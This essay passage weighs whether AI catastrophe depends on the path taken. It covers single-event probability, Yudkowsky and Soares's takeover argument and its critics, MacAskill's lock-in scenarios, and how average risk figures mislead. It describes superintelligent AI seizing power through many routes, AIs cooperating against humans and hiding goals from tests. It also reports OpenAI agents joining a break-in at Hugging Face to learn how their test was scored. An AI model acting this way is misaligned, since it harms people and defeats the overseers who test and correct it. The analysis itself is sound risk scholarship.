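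Responses to an accident can last long after people have forgotten its details. A law that required companies to report incidents and let outsiders investigate them could reduce accidents for decades, as similar rules have in aviation. A voluntary accord could lapse as soon as the companies or the next president lost interest. The break-in made both easier to propose, but which one lasts may depend on who wins the next elections and whether another serious incident happens first.

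## Whether an AI catastrophe depends on the path taken

A catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humans could happen only once, so people can't count such events and check whether next year's number fits the trend, as they can with AI incidents. This is the hardest objection to the climate reply, which relies on averaging over many events.

### What a probability for one event can mean

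This objection is decisive under the mathematician Richard von Mises's definition of probability, which is an outcome's share of the results in an endless series of repetitions. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) explains that under this definition, it makes no sense to give a probability to something that nobody can repeat. Popper tried to avoid this conclusion by defining probability as a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. On his view, a single radioactive atom can have a 50% chance of decaying within a day. But physicists know that figure only because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms, and nobody has comparable observations of superintelligence being built.

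The main alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how to measure a degree of belief with a bet. Yours is 30% for an event if you think 30 pence is a fair price at which to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event happens.

Such beliefs have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Anna gives a 30% chance to an AI takeover and a 20% chance to a dictator's takeover, and thinks they can't both happen, but gives only a 40% chance to one or the other. A gambler could sell her two separate bets, each paying £1, for a total of 50 pence, buy the combined £1 bet from her for 40, and keep 10 pence whatever happened. Bets on the end of the world are awkward because the winner can't spend the money. The encyclopedia mentions a man who placed one anyway during the solar eclipse of 1999, which would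 have paid him a million pounds. Some philosophers therefore ask only what price a person considers fair, not whether they would really bet.

Consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Someone who is 99.5% sure of extinction and someone who is 0.1% sure can both pass the gambler's test. Calibration is a stricter test because about 30% of the things a person calls 30% likely must happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats every probability as the prediction of some method, and judges the method by its calibration over a set of cases. On this view, a one-off event can have a probability if it belongs with other events on which people can test the method.

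The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on which other events we compare it with. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of Alice, whose chance of dying within a year depends on which group of people we compare her with. Estimates for AI vary far more. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) found that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the comparisons were chosen and combined.

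These are good reasons to distrust any particular number, but the question is still meaningful. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* points out that everyone who uses a probability eventually applies it to a single case. A surgeon may have figures from thousands of operations, but the patient uses them to decide about one. Similarly, a city that builds a sea wall is acting on the odds for the 2050s, a decade that will happen only once.

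A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster gave the right probability of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2056, another gives 4%, and we consider them equally credible. If 2056 arrives without a catastrophe, we should favour the second forecaster by only 62% to 38%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare them. Nor do the losses average out as they do in insurance. An insurer with a million customers can expect to lose about the predicted amount, but a 5% chance of extinction means a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 95% chance that nobody does.

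### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know how AI development will end without comparing it with similar cases. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), separates hard calls, which depend on details nobody can foresee, from easy calls, which come out the same whatever the details are. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. You can predict that your lottery ticket won't win tomorrow without being able to predict the winning numbers, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without being able to predict where each molecule will go. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* adds the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose human opponents can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

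These predictions work for different reasons. The lottery prediction relies on long odds. If players choose six numbers from 49, only one of about 14 million equally likely combinations wins the jackpot.

The ice prediction relies on a physical equilibrium. A 20-gram ice cube contains about 7 × 10²³ molecules, and nearly every path they could take leads to the same final state. If we ignore escaping heat, we can calculate that a 20-gram cube at 0°C in 200 grams of water at 80°C will produce a drink at about 65°C.

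The chess prediction depends on Stockfish steering the game toward a win. Most ways of moving the pieces don't lead to one, but Stockfish keeps choosing moves that do, whatever its opponent tries. An expert pinball player keeps a chaotic ball under control in much the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares need steering to get from what a superintelligence wants to what will happen. They need long odds to show that what it wants will be fatal, because they think very few of the goals that training might produce would leave people alive. Equilibrium plays no part, since no known law of physics draws all minds towards the same goal. Quirk complains that the physics analogy hints at a level of confidence that belongs to natural laws. The full argument adds at least five premises about AI:

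1. A superintelligence will have goals and pursue them persistently.
2. Its goals won't be the ones its developers wanted.
3. Almost any other goal, pursued with enough power, will lead it to kill people or take what they need to live.
4. Nobody will be able to stop it.
5. Developers won't be able to learn enough from weaker systems to get the goals right beforehand.

If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 59% chance. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each premise has to be about 99% likely. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* answers such complaints by saying that the book argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. This describes the book's thesis fairly, but a prediction is an easy call only if people can be very sure of it.

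Even on this view, the path matters because the prediction applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to prevent that.

### Whether training is like a lottery

We can trust the lottery prediction because we know how the machine draws the numbers, but nobody knows how training produces goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on an analogy with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left us with a taste for ice cream. An alien who studied our ancestors' diet could hardly have predicted that. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

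In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals but denies that the AI would therefore seize it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe requires an AI that wants power so much that it is willing to disempower all of humanity to get it.

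Small errors in training don't obviously lead to catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what people want, but it wouldn't be dangerous. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be. The AI might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might value something else so much that the achievable gains outweigh, in its view, any harm to humans.

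The second kind could turn a modest flaw into a fatal one as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose an AI counts the end of human control as a loss of a million points and each star system it acquires as a gain of one. It would leave people in charge if it could reach a thousand stars, but not if it could reach the hundred billion or more in our galaxy. This assumes that the AI adds up gains and losses. It might instead refuse to take control whatever the gain, as most people would refuse to rob a bank however much money it held.

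Thorstad also notes that language models understand human values much better than the simple systems in older examples of misalignment. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task to finish. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to take power from people.

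Quirk found twelve predictions that the book describes as easy calls. One failed, because Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that almost anyone would have expected to kill her. The predictions about AI that have already come true, such as that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens, concern what capable systems can do, so they provide little support for predictions about what a superintelligence will ultimately want.

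### Whether a superintelligence would win

Even Stockfish will lose to a competent opponent if it has only a king and the opponent has a king and a queen. Kraus similarly argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could make it harder to produce a plague, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes. Billions of other capable AI agents might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents could work together and leave humans out.

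They also argue that a superintelligence would have many ways to win and would need only one to work. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, at least one would work 89% of the time. *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, says the book's takeover story isn't a prediction, because any one path is unlikely but "many paths lead to the same destination". This is a good argument that people should not feel safe just because they can block a particular plan. But a single defence, such as close monitoring, could block many plans at once, and we can't infer from the number of ways to win whether the AI would try.

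Kraus also objects that society in the story does not change as AI advances. Its AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers barely test it for safety, and intelligence agencies blame its attacks on human hackers. In reality, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and by then the Hugging Face break-in had made governments and the public much more alert. Still, OpenAI took about a week to trace the break-in to its own agents, and a more capable system might need less than a week.

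### Whether there is only one try

The fifth premise is the closest to the single-run objection. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces the version on the book's website. In that version, developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and the alignment then has to hold under new conditions that the AI's power creates and that developers can't safely test in advance.

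*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends this premise with examples from space travel. Engineers designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software from Earth so that they could fix problems after launch. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send another update to correct the error.

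The essay also rejects the argument that developers will get many tries because AI improves in small steps. It argues that many tries at the steps can still leave only one chance at the overall outcome. A company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders may get only one chance to make the business succeed. France likewise fought many battles in 1940 but had only one chance to avoid losing the war.

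In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that nobody can learn from extinction, but argues that this alone doesn't make it likely. You couldn't learn from a sip of poisoned water if it killed you, but you still drink from a new bottle because poison is very unlikely. People landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after learning enough from safer tests. The risk from AI depends mainly on whether tests on weaker AI can teach developers enough, and a powerful AI that hides its goals would make that much harder.

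In *More Was Possible*, Collier thinks the one-try premise depends on a sudden leap in ability. If AI improves continuously, lessons from each generation should mostly apply to the next. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs such a leap. Recent evidence doesn't settle whether progress is continuous. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but overall capability scores showed no matching jump. Even with steady progress, AI could eventually become capable enough that a failure would be irreversible, although developers would have had more practice by then.

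Small differences in the path to superintelligence may greatly change the chance of catastrophe. A commenter on *The problem*, an essay by Yudkowsky's research institute, estimates that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if nearly human-level AI existed for three years before superintelligence. This is one person's judgement, but if it is even roughly right, the outcome is not easy to predict.

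Carlsmith also points out that a takeover could happen in different ways. One AI might be able to do it alone, or several might have to cooperate. Many AIs could also disempower people without cooperating, by seizing power at about the same time or over a longer period. Governments and companies may be able to prevent a lone AI from taking over by making sure that no single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. If the attempts are spread over a longer period, people have more time to notice and correct each one. Cooperation and simultaneous attempts are harder to prevent if people rely on some AIs to guard against others.

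In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gives a range of 1% to 40%. He thinks how AI comes to accelerate its own development matters much more than when. In her 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar also found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Because the premises about training and testing are so uncertain, this seems a better summary of the evidence than a confident conclusion either way.

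### Several endings that could last

If a superintelligence can steer the world toward its goals, the outcome depends less on later events and more on the goals it starts with. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all the possible outcomes are fatal. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that they could differ enormously, and that people could also use AI to make their own choices permanent.

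MacAskill is replying to the view that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods, as 100 extra heads eventually make little difference to a long series of coin tosses. People who hold this view often treat extinction as the one exception. He answers that some other effects could also be path-dependent, last for a large part of civilisation's future, and predictably make that future better or worse.

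He concedes that hardly anything has lasted so far, but argues that this is weak evidence about the future. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He thinks history has kept changing because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, inventions upset the existing order, and rivals interfere. New technology could weaken all of these causes.

His most detailed example starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. A government that dominated the world could try to make its constitution permanent as follows:

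1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI control over the police and the army, which by then consist largely of robots and other AI systems.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts the original version to check whether its successors still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. The plan requires solving the alignment problem first, because an AGI with slightly wrong goals would preserve the mistake as faithfully as it would preserve the constitution.

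Other technologies could remove the effects of death and generational change. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. A ruler could also design new people or AIs to support the regime, and would then hardly need to spy on them. Even without a ruler, people might make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer, for instance, might choose to become unable to doubt their faith.

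A world that had already discovered nearly everything would face few disruptive inventions. A single dominant government would have no foreign rival to overthrow it, and a dictator who never had to hear an opposing argument would be less likely to change their mind. Even among rivals, the distribution of power could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack.

MacAskill thinks space settlement might have that effect. If star systems are easy to defend, whichever groups claim them first could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time. Groups could start claiming star systems surprisingly early, since by his estimate the sun produces enough energy within minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

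Some of these mechanisms are much more speculative than others. Rulers have always tried to stay in power, while nobody knows how hard it would be to attack another star system. MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will occur. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI will begin to speed up its own progress explosively within ten years. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

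Barnett and colleagues compared history to a stream running down to a single valley floor. MacAskill also compares it to something rolling downhill, but in a landscape with several valleys. If he is right, early events could determine which outcome the world reaches.

### When effects wash out

Whether an early advantage lasts depends on whether the danger of losing it falls quickly enough. A government with a 10% chance of losing power in each decade has only a 12% chance of surviving 200 years, and it will almost certainly lose power eventually.

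MacAskill thinks a government could avoid eventually losing power by using each period in power to secure a longer one. It might first secure ten years, then use them to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. If its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead levels off above zero, the government will eventually fall. So the wash-out objection holds unless technology can keep reducing the risk of disruption.

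A reader of MacAskill's summary suggests that competition might keep changing the world if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight indefinitely, and natural selection could act among them. MacAskill would have to argue that defence becomes strong enough to protect all of them, or that one of them wins early. Past advantages in defence, such as castles and trenches, didn't last.

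The claim that we can predict whether a lasting effect is good seems weaker. A permanent law could preserve a mistake or protect a right, and people who lived for thousands of years might become wiser rather than more rigid. But this uncertainty doesn't affect whether the outcome depends on the path, because a change can last forever even if nobody knew beforehand whether it would be an improvement.

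MacAskill also argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. On those figures, human extinction would have only about a one-in-four chance of leaving our part of the universe permanently empty. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. To call that worse in the long run, we have to judge the quality of different civilisations, and people who think all effects except extinction wash out say we can't usefully do this.

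### What an average risk hides

The date of a catastrophe can be unpredictable even if its overall probability is well defined. Suppose the risk is 1% every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 years is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Even someone who knew a catastrophe would happen within those 30 years would have at most a 4% chance of naming the right year. In this case the risk is climate-like, because no particular event changes it.

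Now suppose that events in the next few years fix the yearly risk at either 0.1% or 5%, with equal chances. Companies and governments might, for example, agree on a slow and careful approach to superintelligence, or they might race:

| What early events lead to | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The safer course | 0.1% | 3% |
| The more dangerous course | 5% | 79% |
| Average before anyone knows which | | 41% |

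A forecast of 41% for the 30-year risk is correct, but once early events have fixed the course, the risk is either much lower or much higher. It would be wrong to apply the average yearly risk, 2.55%, to every year. That would give a 30-year risk of 54%, because it ignores what people learn by surviving. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the world is on the safer course rises from 50% to 62%.

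A constant yearly risk of about 1.7% would also give 41% over 30 years. In that case, removing the risk entirely for one year would reduce the total by about one percentage point, whichever year people choose. If early events decide the course instead, raising the chance of the safer course from 50% to 60% would cut the total from 41% to 33%, but people can do that only before the course is fixed. People can't tell from the 41% total alone whether they have such a deadline.

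Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about the risk covers several orders of magnitude, because a few very dangerous possibilities can raise the average far above the risk in a typical one. The average is therefore a poor guide to which kind of world we probably live in. But someone who has to decide how much to spend on safety before finding out should still use it, because the dangerous possibilities account for most of the expected deaths.

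The calculation also assumes that nobody can leave the dangerous course. If people on it had a 10% chance each year of switching to the safer one, its 30-year risk would fall from 79% to about 36%. A public alarm, a treaty or a better way to test models could make switching possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that possibility to disappear once a superintelligence exists, and MacAskill worries that an entrenched dictatorship could remove it even if the AI does exactly what its owners want.
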